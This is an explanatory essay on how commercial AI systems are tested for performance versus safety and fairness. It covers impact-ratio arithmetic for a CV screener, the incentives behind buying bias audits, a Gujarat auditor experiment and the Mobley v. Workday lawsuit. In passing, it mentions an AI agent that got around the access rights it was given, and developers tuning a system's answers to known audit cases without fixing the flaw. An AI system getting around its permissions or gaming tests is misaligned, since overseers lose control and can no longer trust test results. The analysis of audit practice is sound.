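# Testing commercial AI for performance and testing it for safety and ethics

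## Testing what an AI system does well and testing what harm it does

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, summarise medical records, answer customers and look for fraud. Somebody tests such a system before a company sells or adopts it, and sometimes afterwards. The tester runs it on chosen cases or reviews its record in use, then compares the results with a standard. A systematic test against criteria set in advance is often called an audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term for everything from risk assessments before release to checks of legal compliance.

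A *performance test* measures how well a system does its task, in terms of accuracy, speed, cost and hours saved. A *safety test* looks for ways the system can cause harm, whether through failure, through misuse or by working as designed. A *test of ethical acceptability* examines whether the system's effects on people, including those who never chose to use it, are fair and respect their rights.

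The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, similarly defines performance in *Article 3* as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider decides what that purpose is, so a system can perform perfectly by this definition and still do harm that the purpose doesn't cover. Safety tests also require a judgement about what counts as harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 standardised safety tests, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) therefore call performance tests descriptive and safety tests normative. They add that safety depends on who uses a system and in what setting, whereas task proficiency can be scored without considering either.

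### Who tests, who pays and what they test

An AI system's *provider* is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. For example, a software company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The applicants are *affected persons*, the people the system makes decisions about or responds to. The *tester* carries out the test, and the *client*, usually the provider or the deployer, commissions and pays for it. The client and tester agree on a *scope*, the list of questions the tester will answer, so even a good tester will leave questions outside it unanswered.

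In first-party testing, the organisation that made the system tests it. In third-party testing, an outside body does, but that term covers very different arrangements. Cen and Alur use "external auditors" for outsiders who work for the audited organisation under a contract, which typically sets the scope of the audit. They reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others whom the organisation does not hire.

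In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who write as practising auditors at the company BABL AI, define independence differently. They argue that an auditor can be paid by the audited company and still be independent, as financial auditors are, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They class an outside contractor's work without such safeguards as self-assessment. They also report that the results and procedures of most auditing efforts are unpublished, often because of the client's confidentiality agreement. Outside researchers therefore see only some commercial testing, and cannot assume that an unpublished test never took place.

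Testers may also be looking at different objects. A *model* is the trained core of a system, such as a language model. An *application* is the product that a company builds on the model, with its own instructions, data, filters and users. The distinction matters a good deal for safety, because a model's tendency to produce something harmful turns into actual harm only at the rate at which users give it the occasion. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for this:

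estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, such requests made up about 5 queries in 10,000. Multiplying the 2.2% it didn't refuse by that frequency gives roughly one harmful answer in 100,000 queries. If the same model answered a helpline for teenagers where one query in twenty concerned self-harm (an invented figure), the estimate would rise to about one in 900, a hundred times higher, even with the same refusal rate. A provider could not have found this by testing the model alone, because it depends on what the helpline's callers ask.

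### A CV-screening tool

An invented case shows how a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. An employer is considering a tool that reads CVs and picks applicants for interview. It tries the tool on 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, which its recruiters have already judged. The tool selects 180 of the men and 84 of the women. The trial is a success as a performance test, because the tool agrees with the recruiters on 90% of the applications and saves them many hours. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) observed in 2023 guidance that employers' reasons for adopting such tools include saving time and effort, increasing objectivity and reducing bias.

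The selection rates look different. The tool selected 180 of 600 men, or 30%, and 84 of 400 women, or 21%. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

In the trial, then, a woman's chance of selection was seven-tenths of a man's.

A long-standing American rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, sets the threshold at 0.80. Four federal agencies adopted it jointly in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a disproportionately bad outcome for a group, and generally do not treat a rate above that threshold as such evidence. The CV tool selected 84 women, 12 fewer than it needed to reach the threshold. It would have had to select 120 to match the rate for men.

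The line is approximate, and the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If a tool picks three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1.00, so the figure means little. If a tool picks 30% of 6,000 men and 25.5% of 4,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, which is above the line. But chance would almost never produce a gap of that size in so large a group, and the agencies could still treat it as adverse impact if it mattered in practice. The numbers in the invented trial are large enough to take seriously, because if the tool were equally likely to select a man and a woman, a gap of nine percentage points would occur by chance fewer than two times in a thousand.

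The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. They also direct the agencies to look first at the hiring process as a whole, so if later interviews evened out the numbers, the agencies would not usually examine the screening tool separately.

A tester could not have found the problem from the tool's 90% agreement with the recruiters. Suppose the recruiters had themselves chosen 180 men and 84 women from the pile. The tool disagrees with them on 100 applications. It might pass 30 men and 20 women whom they turned down, and turn down 30 men and 20 women whom they passed. Its agreement with them would then be 90% for both men and women, so even a tester who broke the figure down by sex would find nothing wrong.

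| Tool | Men selected | Women selected | Agreement with recruiters | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool on trial | 180 | 84 | 90% | 0.70 |
| An exact copy of the recruiters | 180 | 84 | 100% | 0.70 |
| The recruiters' choices plus 36 more women | 180 | 120 | 96.4% | 1.00 |

Perfect agreement reproduces the recruiters' ratio exactly. The rival that selects men and women at equal rates loses marks for it, since each of the 36 additional women counts as an error. (Agreement is also a flattering measure when most applicants fail. A tool that rejected everybody would agree with these recruiters 73.6% of the time.)

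None of this proves that the recruiters were prejudiced, because the men in the pile may have been better qualified on average. An impact ratio cannot separate that explanation from bias. Cen and Alur consider the minimum for a meaningful audit to be what they call black-box access, which lets a tester feed the tool inputs of their own choosing. A tester with this access could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This would show whether the tool reacts to the name, but not whether the things it rewards have anything to do with the work.

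For that, the employer needs evidence about the job. Under the Guidelines, one way to validate a selection procedure is to show with data that it predicts important elements of job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks the same of any résumé screener: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Agreement with past recruiters doesn't answer that question, because recruiters' choices are guesses about performance, and the employer has no record of how rejected applicants would have done.

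The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal outcomes, without regard to the employer's likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It adds that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, and that employment practices should count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its version of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Other agencies' versions would stay in force, as would the statute that lets applicants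 sue over disparate impact.

The objection is serious against using 0.80 as a quota but much weaker against calculating the ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence for intentional discrimination. It also complains about the burden on employers, noting that an employer often will not know whether its procedures have an adverse impact until it has run a study.

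### Where accuracy and safety overlap

The two kinds of test are easy to separate for the CV tool because its accuracy and its unfairness show up in different numbers, but often a single score covers both performance and harm. Suppose a system summarises patients' records for hospital doctors, and 970 of 1,000 summaries contain no factual error, giving a performance score of 97%. Among the other 30, one may give the wrong date for a letter and another may omit an allergy to penicillin. The score counts these two errors equally, although the omission also puts the patient in danger.

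The same 1,000 summaries could be used for a safety test if the tester sorted the errors by their possible consequences and how likely those were. Yu and colleagues take this approach from safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of an event with its severity. They also argue that some familiar technical failures belong under safety, such as distribution shift, in which a system loses accuracy on data unlike the data it learned from. If a summariser that learned from adults' records is used on a children's ward, its loss of accuracy could harm the children.

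Better performance can also mean more danger. Yu and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-5 and the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but it may be judged worse on safety because it can help with designing a weapon, which GPT-2 cannot do. Some of the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor is also useful for designing weapons.

A system can also be accurate and harm nobody by malfunctioning, yet still be unacceptable. Suppose the CV tool learned to infer from career histories which applicants were likely to take parental leave, was nearly always right, and gave them lower scores. Improving the accuracy of those inferences would make the tool worse. A good impact ratio doesn't guarantee that a tool is useful, either. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 over a large pool, but would be no use to the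 employer or the best-qualified applicants.

When a company reports that it tested a medical tool for accuracy, it has probably also learned something about the tool's safety. How much it learned depends on whether anyone looked at the consequences of the errors. The most workable way to classify a test is by the question the tester set out to answer and the result they recorded, because the data alone are not enough to classify it.

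### Three claims about commercial testing

People who worry that companies test AI for the wrong things may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is that clients mostly buy performance tests. Checking this requires finding out which tests providers and deployers pay for. The employer pleased with its 90% figure and its saved hours is an invented example, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

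The claim that voluntary testing leaves out harm could be false even if clients buy little except performance tests, since providers may look for harm in-house and academics or journalists may do so at their own expense. The claim could also be only partly true, because a deployer has more reason to worry about a system that leaks the deployer's data than about one that is unfair to applicants it will never meet.

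The remaining claim is that laws can get AI systems tested for harm. New York City requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools, and the EU AI Act applies its main testing duties to systems it classes as "high-risk", including some recruitment software. The 2026 amendment to the Act restates the aims of ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and of promoting the uptake of AI (Council of the EU, 2026). It also postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so their effects are still to come. A legal duty to test can fail if companies ignore it or if the prescribed test is too narrow to find the harm. An employer may also run the required test, get 0.70, publish the figure and go on using the tool.

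## Why a buyer would pay for one test and not the other

An employer that buys a performance test and skips a bias test may not be careless or hostile to its applicants. It may simply have worked out what each test is worth to it. A test is useful to a client only if the result might change what the client does, so its value depends on how likely that change is and how much the client would gain from it:

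value of a test = chance that it changes a decision × client's gain from the change

The test is worth buying if this value exceeds its cost.

### The arithmetic for the CV-screening tool

Suppose the employer can buy a performance test or a bias test of its CV-screening tool for €20,000 each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The performance test has a 30% chance of showing that the tool does its job badly, which would save the employer from a €200,000 mistake in licence fees and wasted interviews. The test is therefore worth three times its price:

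0.30 × €200,000 = €60,000

The bias test also has a 30% chance of finding a problem, and this problem is larger. A biased tool would do €500,000 of harm to applicants, mostly in lost wages. But the employer expects to bear only 5% of that, or €25,000, for instance through claims from a few applicants. To the employer, the test is worth much less than it costs:

0.30 × 5% × €500,000 = €7,500

If the employer bore all the harm, the same test would be worth €150,000 to it. The employer would bear the whole cost of a useless tool but only a twentieth of the cost of an unfair one, so it has much more reason to test whether the tool works than whether it is fair. The rest of the cost of unfairness would fall on people outside the transaction, which economists call an *externality*.

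The bias test starts to pay when the employer's share of the harm passes about 13%:

€20,000 ÷ (0.30 × €500,000) = 13.3%

| Employer's share of the harm | Value of the bias test to the employer | Value minus the €20,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €7,500 | −€12,500 |
| 13.3% | €20,000 | €0 |
| 15% | €22,500 | €2,500 |
| 50% | €75,000 | €55,000 |
| 100% | €150,000 | €130,000 |

The applicants are unlikely to buy the test themselves, because they don't know one another, may not know that the employer uses the tool, and cannot make the employer hand over its data. Sharing the price would otherwise be worthwhile for them. If the harm would fall on 400 people, each stands to lose €1,250, and €50 from each would cover the test.

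Liability, fines and lost customers all raise the employer's share. If that share starts at 5%, a one-in-ten chance that applicants sue and recover the full €500,000 adds €50,000 to the employer's expected loss and brings its share to 15%, which makes the test worth buying. A 2% chance of a €1 million fine would instead add only four percentage points, which isn't enough alone. A further 2.5% chance of bad publicity that costs €1 million in lost custom would bring the share to 14%, which is just enough. A manager who, out of conscience, counts each euro of harm to an applicant as ten cents of harm to the company will also buy the test.

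The example so far assumes that repairing the tool costs the employer nothing. If the repair costs €30,000, an employer that bears €25,000 of the harm will leave the tool as it is, whatever the bias test result, so the test is worth nothing to that employer. It would pay €20,000 for the test only if its share of the harm reached about 19%.

This reasoning applies only to safety tests for harm to outsiders. A leak of the employer's own confidential files could cost the employer €200,000, and a test with a 30% chance of preventing it would be worth €60,000, the same as the performance test.

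### Measuring the harm and judging the test

Bias can also be harder to measure than productivity. The employer already has its recruiters' decisions and knows how many hours they work. It may not know its applicants' ages or disabilities, and people wrongly rejected by a tool rarely find out.

Even plaintiffs with a court's help have lacked data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit, job applicants allege that the software company Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday has pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from the defence contained no ages. The court also found that Workday has no legal right to obtain its customers' applicant data on demand. A provider may therefore be the only party able to repair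 a tool, yet lack the records that would show what is wrong with it, because its customers hold them.

A client that wants a safety test may struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpreting an audit's result properly requires knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used. An auditor with only black-box access may miss rare failures. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024.

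A client can check a performance test against its own experience, for example by seeing whether a tool that was supposed to save 20 hours a week does so, but it can't check a clean bias report this way. If a thorough test costs €20,000, a superficial one costs €5,000 and both end in a similar certificate, many clients will take the cheaper one, and careful testers will find it hard to charge for the extra work. Similarly, an Imperial College London study of the UK defence and security sector found that confusion over what testers offer holds back demand for AI *assurance*, which broadly means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and reporting the result.

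The problem affects performance too when the buyer has to rely on the seller's figures. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* says that buyers have no reliable, independent way to know whether a system will perform as promised, and that vendors cannot credibly show that theirs is better. Resaro sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But an employer can at least run a performance trial like the one with 1,000 CVs, and it has its own money at stake.

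### When a bad result becomes evidence

A bias test can create a liability as well as prevent one. Suppose the employer bears 15% of future harm, so that the test is worth €22,500, but it has already used the tool for a year and may have done another €500,000 of harm. If the tool is biased, the test will leave a document saying so in the employer's files. Suppose this document raises the chance that last year's applicants recover their losses from 10% to 20%. The expected cost is:

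0.30 × 0.10 × €500,000 = €15,000

That reduces the value of the test to €7,500, and the employer is better off not knowing the result. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore lead an employer to test a new tool but avoid testing an old one.

Lawyers can reduce this risk. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She held that the data was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. Workday had stated that its attorneys curated the data, that the overall purpose of the testing was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in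 a published fact sheet, but the judge held that disclosing the tests' existence outside the litigation was not enough.

Maatman and colleagues, of the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to run their bias tests under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege can protect the results. This makes it safer to look for bias, so some companies may test that otherwise wouldn't. It also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people suing it. But a company weakens its claim to privilege if it uses the results for ordinary business decisions, which could discourage it from using them to improve its products.

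### Testers who depend on the client

Even a client that pays for a test may not get an honest one. If the client chooses the tester and wants a good report to show others, testers known to be lenient will win more work. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

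Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and take samples. Under the rules, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to renew its certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

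The researchers worked with the regulator and included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half in a treatment group and left the others under the old system. For the treatment plants they changed several things at once over two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
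- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

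In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where it did not depend on the plant, so the improvement cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the new scheme. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the other group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

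Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could undermine the higher fees by bribing the auditor. Random checks alone would do little if auditors still needed plants to rehire them.

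### How far the experiment carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and buyers of AI tests can have different incentives from buyers of pollution audits. In Gujarat the law required the audit and the report went to a regulator, so the owner of a polluting plant had a strong reason to want a false one. An employer that commissions a private test to decide whether to buy a CV tool wants the truth, at least about performance, and gains nothing from a lenient tester. The experiment is a better guide to tests whose results a client will show to customers, a court or a regulator.

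The checks would also be harder to reproduce for AI. Two laboratories can sample the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit. Two AI testers could calculate the impact ratio from the same hiring records, but for many other harms they would first have to agree on what to measure. An AI tester also has less need to falsify results, because a client that wants a good report can often get one by agreeing on a narrow scope with the tester.

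Plants in Gujarat had good reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them at least once in the year before the study. Honest AI audits would probably have less effect where nobody punishes a bad result.

The result about incentives does carry over. The experiment does not refute Lam and colleagues' argument that a paid auditor can be independent under rigorous safeguards, since the treatment auditors were paid too. But it suggests that certificates and rotation rules are not rigorous enough, because they did not stop auditors from inventing readings for the plants that hired them. A central fund and random assignment worked much better, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* finds no suitable funding mechanism for independent assessments of the most widely used kind of model.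 Philanthropists have provided some of the funding, but unpredictably.

Legal duties to test could also bring in testers who have other business to protect. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) study the audits of online platforms that EU and UK law require. They warn that traditional auditing firms, with their standard procedures, diverse portfolios and subcontractors, could weaken the laws' intended effects.

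### When a safety test does pay

Companies have found reasons to pay outsiders for AI assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market and estimates that they added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Assurance covers both quality and harm, so we can't tell from this total how much clients spend on each.

One reason for a provider to test is scale. If 100 employers use the same biased CV tool and each would do €500,000 of harm with it, the total is €50 million. A provider that could find the bias with one €20,000 test would profit from testing if it bore 0.13% of that harm. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, so by this reasoning even a small chance of losing some of them should make it test. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that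 Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. But scale is a weaker reason to test if every customer sets up the tool differently, as Workday says its customers do, because one test may not cover them all.

Reputation is another reason. In June 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, Workday announced that two outside bodies had accredited its commitment to developing AI responsibly, according to Fortune (2025). A company under suspicion sees some value in an outsider's approval. Whether applicants benefit depends on what the outsider examined, since an assessor can approve a company's commitments and procedures without measuring selection rates.

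Liability could matter more than either, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the most important current test of it for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact.

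The case matters to providers because Workday makes software and hires nobody on its customers' behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that theory holds at trial, providers will bear a larger share of the harm. People Matters reports that the court also ordered Workday to name customers that had used its AI hiring features, so employers are exposed too.

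Workday has lost most of the recent rulings. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants outside the state. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

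The court must next decide how many people can sue together. More than 15,000 have joined a group claim of age discrimination, which the court provisionally approved in May 2025, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions as well. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up that group. It argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

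In the invented example, each applicant lost €1,250, too little to justify a lawsuit, but 400 applicants together could claim €500,000. A decision on whether applicants can sue as a group may therefore change a company's expected share of the harm more than a decision on what counts as discrimination.

For now, most companies face a modest legal threat. Claims Journal reports little litigation so far over employers' use of such tools. Experts say this is partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that an April 2025 executive order told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion goes further. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but after nearly four years the parties in Mobley are still arguing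 about who may join the case.

### Insurance and the demand for outside testing

An insurer that covers many companies has a reason to care about harm that any one of them might ignore. Suppose the employer pays €40,000 a year for liability insurance and the insurer offers a 35% discount for a system that has passed a bias test. The discount saves €14,000 if the system passes, and with a 70% chance of passing, it is worth €9,800 on average. Added to the original €7,500, this brings the value of the test to €17,300 in the first year, which is still less than the test costs, but a second year of the discount would raise the value above the cost.

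The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, examined this idea in a March 2026 paper, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The paper concludes that insurance and assurance could eventually support each other, but that insurance is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need good tests to set their prices, and those tests are still immature. Insurance will also mainly cover legal liability, so it adds little where the people harmed cannot sue.

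Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, adds that most current insurance policies do not mention AI. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance and would gain from more explicit cover. An insurer that covers AI harm without asking about tests could make matters worse, because the employer would then bear less of the harm.

The same report finds that demand for outside assurance falls short of its value, and that regulation, liability or market expectations drive the existing demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) similarly says that regulation has been part of the incentive so far, naming New York City's law and the EU AI Act. This fits the calculation for the CV tool, where the bias test is worth its price to the client only if there is some outside pressure.

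But the Partnership on AI also gives reasons for the low demand for outside testers that have little to do with who bears the harm. In Wahl's account of the report, many organisations don't know what can go wrong with their AI systems, or don't know that they can hire someone to check. Some are waiting for regulators to settle the rules. Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents, and many already have their own testing teams. Low demand is therefore weak evidence that nobody is looking for harm. It isn't evidence that clients prefer performance tests, because outside assurance covers both.

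The proposed remedies differ in how well they would work against a lenient tester. The report recommends that governments consider independent assurance when they buy AI systems, and eventually require it. A provider that would lose a €300,000 contract without a test has good reason to pay €20,000 for one, though it may want only the certificate. A California bill, SB 813, proposed exempting developers from some lawsuits if independent panels had approved their models. According to the report, this would encourage testing but might not divide the risk fairly between developers and the public. The exemption would also make a lenient panel very valuable to a developer, which is the problem the researchers found in Gujarat.

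In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, the Partnership on AI attributes the low demand to an immature field and rejects the idea that deployers don't care about risk. But deployers may well care about the risks they know of and still ignore those that fall on other people. Better information would help an employer that doesn't realise it bears 15% of the harm, but not one that has correctly put its share at 5%.

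## What companies say they test

If the reasoning about the CV tool is right, companies will test AI systems more for usefulness and harm to the company than for harm to outsiders. One way to check this is to ask the people who build and buy the systems.

### Teams that run AI agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied *agents*, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a patient's insurance cover and then preparing a request for approval. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot, and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

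Of the 66 people who said why they had deployed their agent, 80% named higher productivity, 72% fewer hours of human work and 12% lower risk. These figures describe what the companies hoped to gain, not what they tested. "Mitigating risk" on the questionnaire meant using the agent to reduce some existing risk or uncertainty. A bank could deploy an agent purely to save time, leave that box empty and still test the agent thoroughly for harm.

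The reasons probably influence testing, though, because productivity is easy to measure. The teams in the interviews commonly compared how long a task took with the agent and with the alternative. Harm can take longer to appear. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team gets feedback on the agent's work only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

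The researchers also asked survey respondents which methods gave them confidence that their agent consistently produced high-quality output, whatever "high quality" meant in their context. Of the 31 who answered, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used automatic rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share that used human checks at all, although Pan and colleagues describe this group as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. The human methods listed included expert review and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. No option mentioned bias. The 74% could therefore include both experts checking facts and red teams looking for dangerous weaknesses, and the figure doesn't show how many respondents looked for harm.

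A ranking question gives a better idea of priorities. The researchers asked respondents to sort five categories by their importance for development and deployment, and 29 did so:

- 38%, or 11 people, put core technical performance first, which covered reliability, scale and speed.
- 17%, or five people, chose compliance and user trust, which covered privacy and regulation.
- 3%, or one person, chose transparency and governance, which included bias and fairness.

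Governance received only one vote, so a second would have doubled its share. Teams also had to rank the topics against each other, so a team that tests carefully for bias could still put reliability first. Pan and colleagues warn against taking a low rank to mean that a topic is unimportant. Security has no rank of its own because it shared a category with testing and with connecting to older software.

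In the interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they mostly handled by limiting what the agent could do. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything, and three ran them in isolated copies of the live system. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them. These limits can replace some safety tests, because an agent that cannot delete a file doesn't need a test for deleting files by mistake. They do less to protect confidentiality, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. In five of the 20 cases, the security and compliance rules of older systems restricted what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it.

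The interviewers' priorities may partly explain why interviewees said little about outsiders. The interviewers had 11 topics and covered the most important ones first. Success measures came second. The question of who would suffer from safety and security failures came tenth, in a group of topics the interviewers raised only if time allowed.

### The qualities product teams look for

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, asked more directly what teams evaluate and why. Between February and May 2025 they held interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 19 people who work on products built on language models. The group included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Their products included a speech system for healthcare, tools for law enforcement and a creative-writing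 assistant.

Most of the qualities they named concern how well the product does its job. They wanted answers that were truthful, complete and "grounded", meaning supported by the documents the system had retrieved. They also looked for a suitable tone, an engaging story or cost savings. Seventeen of the 19 described collecting user feedback, 15 consulted experts, 13 used automated tests and 12 began with informal "vibe checks", trying the system out and judging whether the results felt right.

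Some of these qualities also affect safety. The engineer on the healthcare product pointed out that one wrong word can negate the rest of a clinical report, so that team's accuracy tests also checked for danger to patients. Other participants discussed safety separately. A researcher on media filtering wanted to join projects early, instead of "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". One data scientist listed things that must not happen, turned each into a requirement and wrote tests for it. A participant who worked on governance for case-management software cited the EU AI Act as a reason to evaluate at all.

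Fairness came up in a less planned way. A team building a chatbot for training support tested it with a varied group of users, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The developers had not noticed the problem. They accepted her criticism, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's instructions, persona or answer length.

van der Maden and colleagues do not count how many teams tested for safety or bias, so these examples show only that some teams did. They do give some idea of whose concerns count. A researcher working on legal documents listed four parties with different ideas of a good result: the employer, who worried most about invented facts, the vendor, the user and the technical staff. The people whose cases the documents describe were not on the list.

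The study's main finding is that 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. A product combines a model, written instructions, a search system and many settings, and a low score doesn't show which part is at fault. The governance specialist asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly on groundedness, and nobody answered. Another participant described teams that heard about a problem late, released the product anyway and never went back to fix it. Results that nobody acts on weaken the case for testing both quality and harm, but a company at least has its own reasons to keep working on a product that customers dislike.

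### Safety testing at Microsoft

Testing is different at Microsoft, which has specialist staff and compulsory reviews. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied how its product teams check features built on language models. They interviewed 26 engineers, managers, data scientists and researchers, then emailed a survey to 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing such features. They received 332 responses, of which 182 covered language models.

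The survey contains something that the studies of agents and smaller product teams lack, a list of harms with a figure for each:

| Practice | Share of respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| General software tests, including reliability and availability | 61.0% |
| Security and vulnerability evaluation | 59.8% |
| Custom measures of output quality | 57.0% |
| Safety evaluation | 55.9% |
| Privacy compliance | 55.8% |
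| Red teaming for harmful behaviour | 48.0% |
| Bias and fairness evaluation | 39.7% |
| Comparison of two live versions (A/B testing) | 36.7% |
| Evaluation of transparency and explainability | 27.9% |

Respondents reported security and safety evaluation about as often as custom quality measures, which is strong evidence that companies don't test only for performance. Microsoft also requires every team to get approval from its internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing a language-model feature, and to apply again after a major change such as a switch to a new model.

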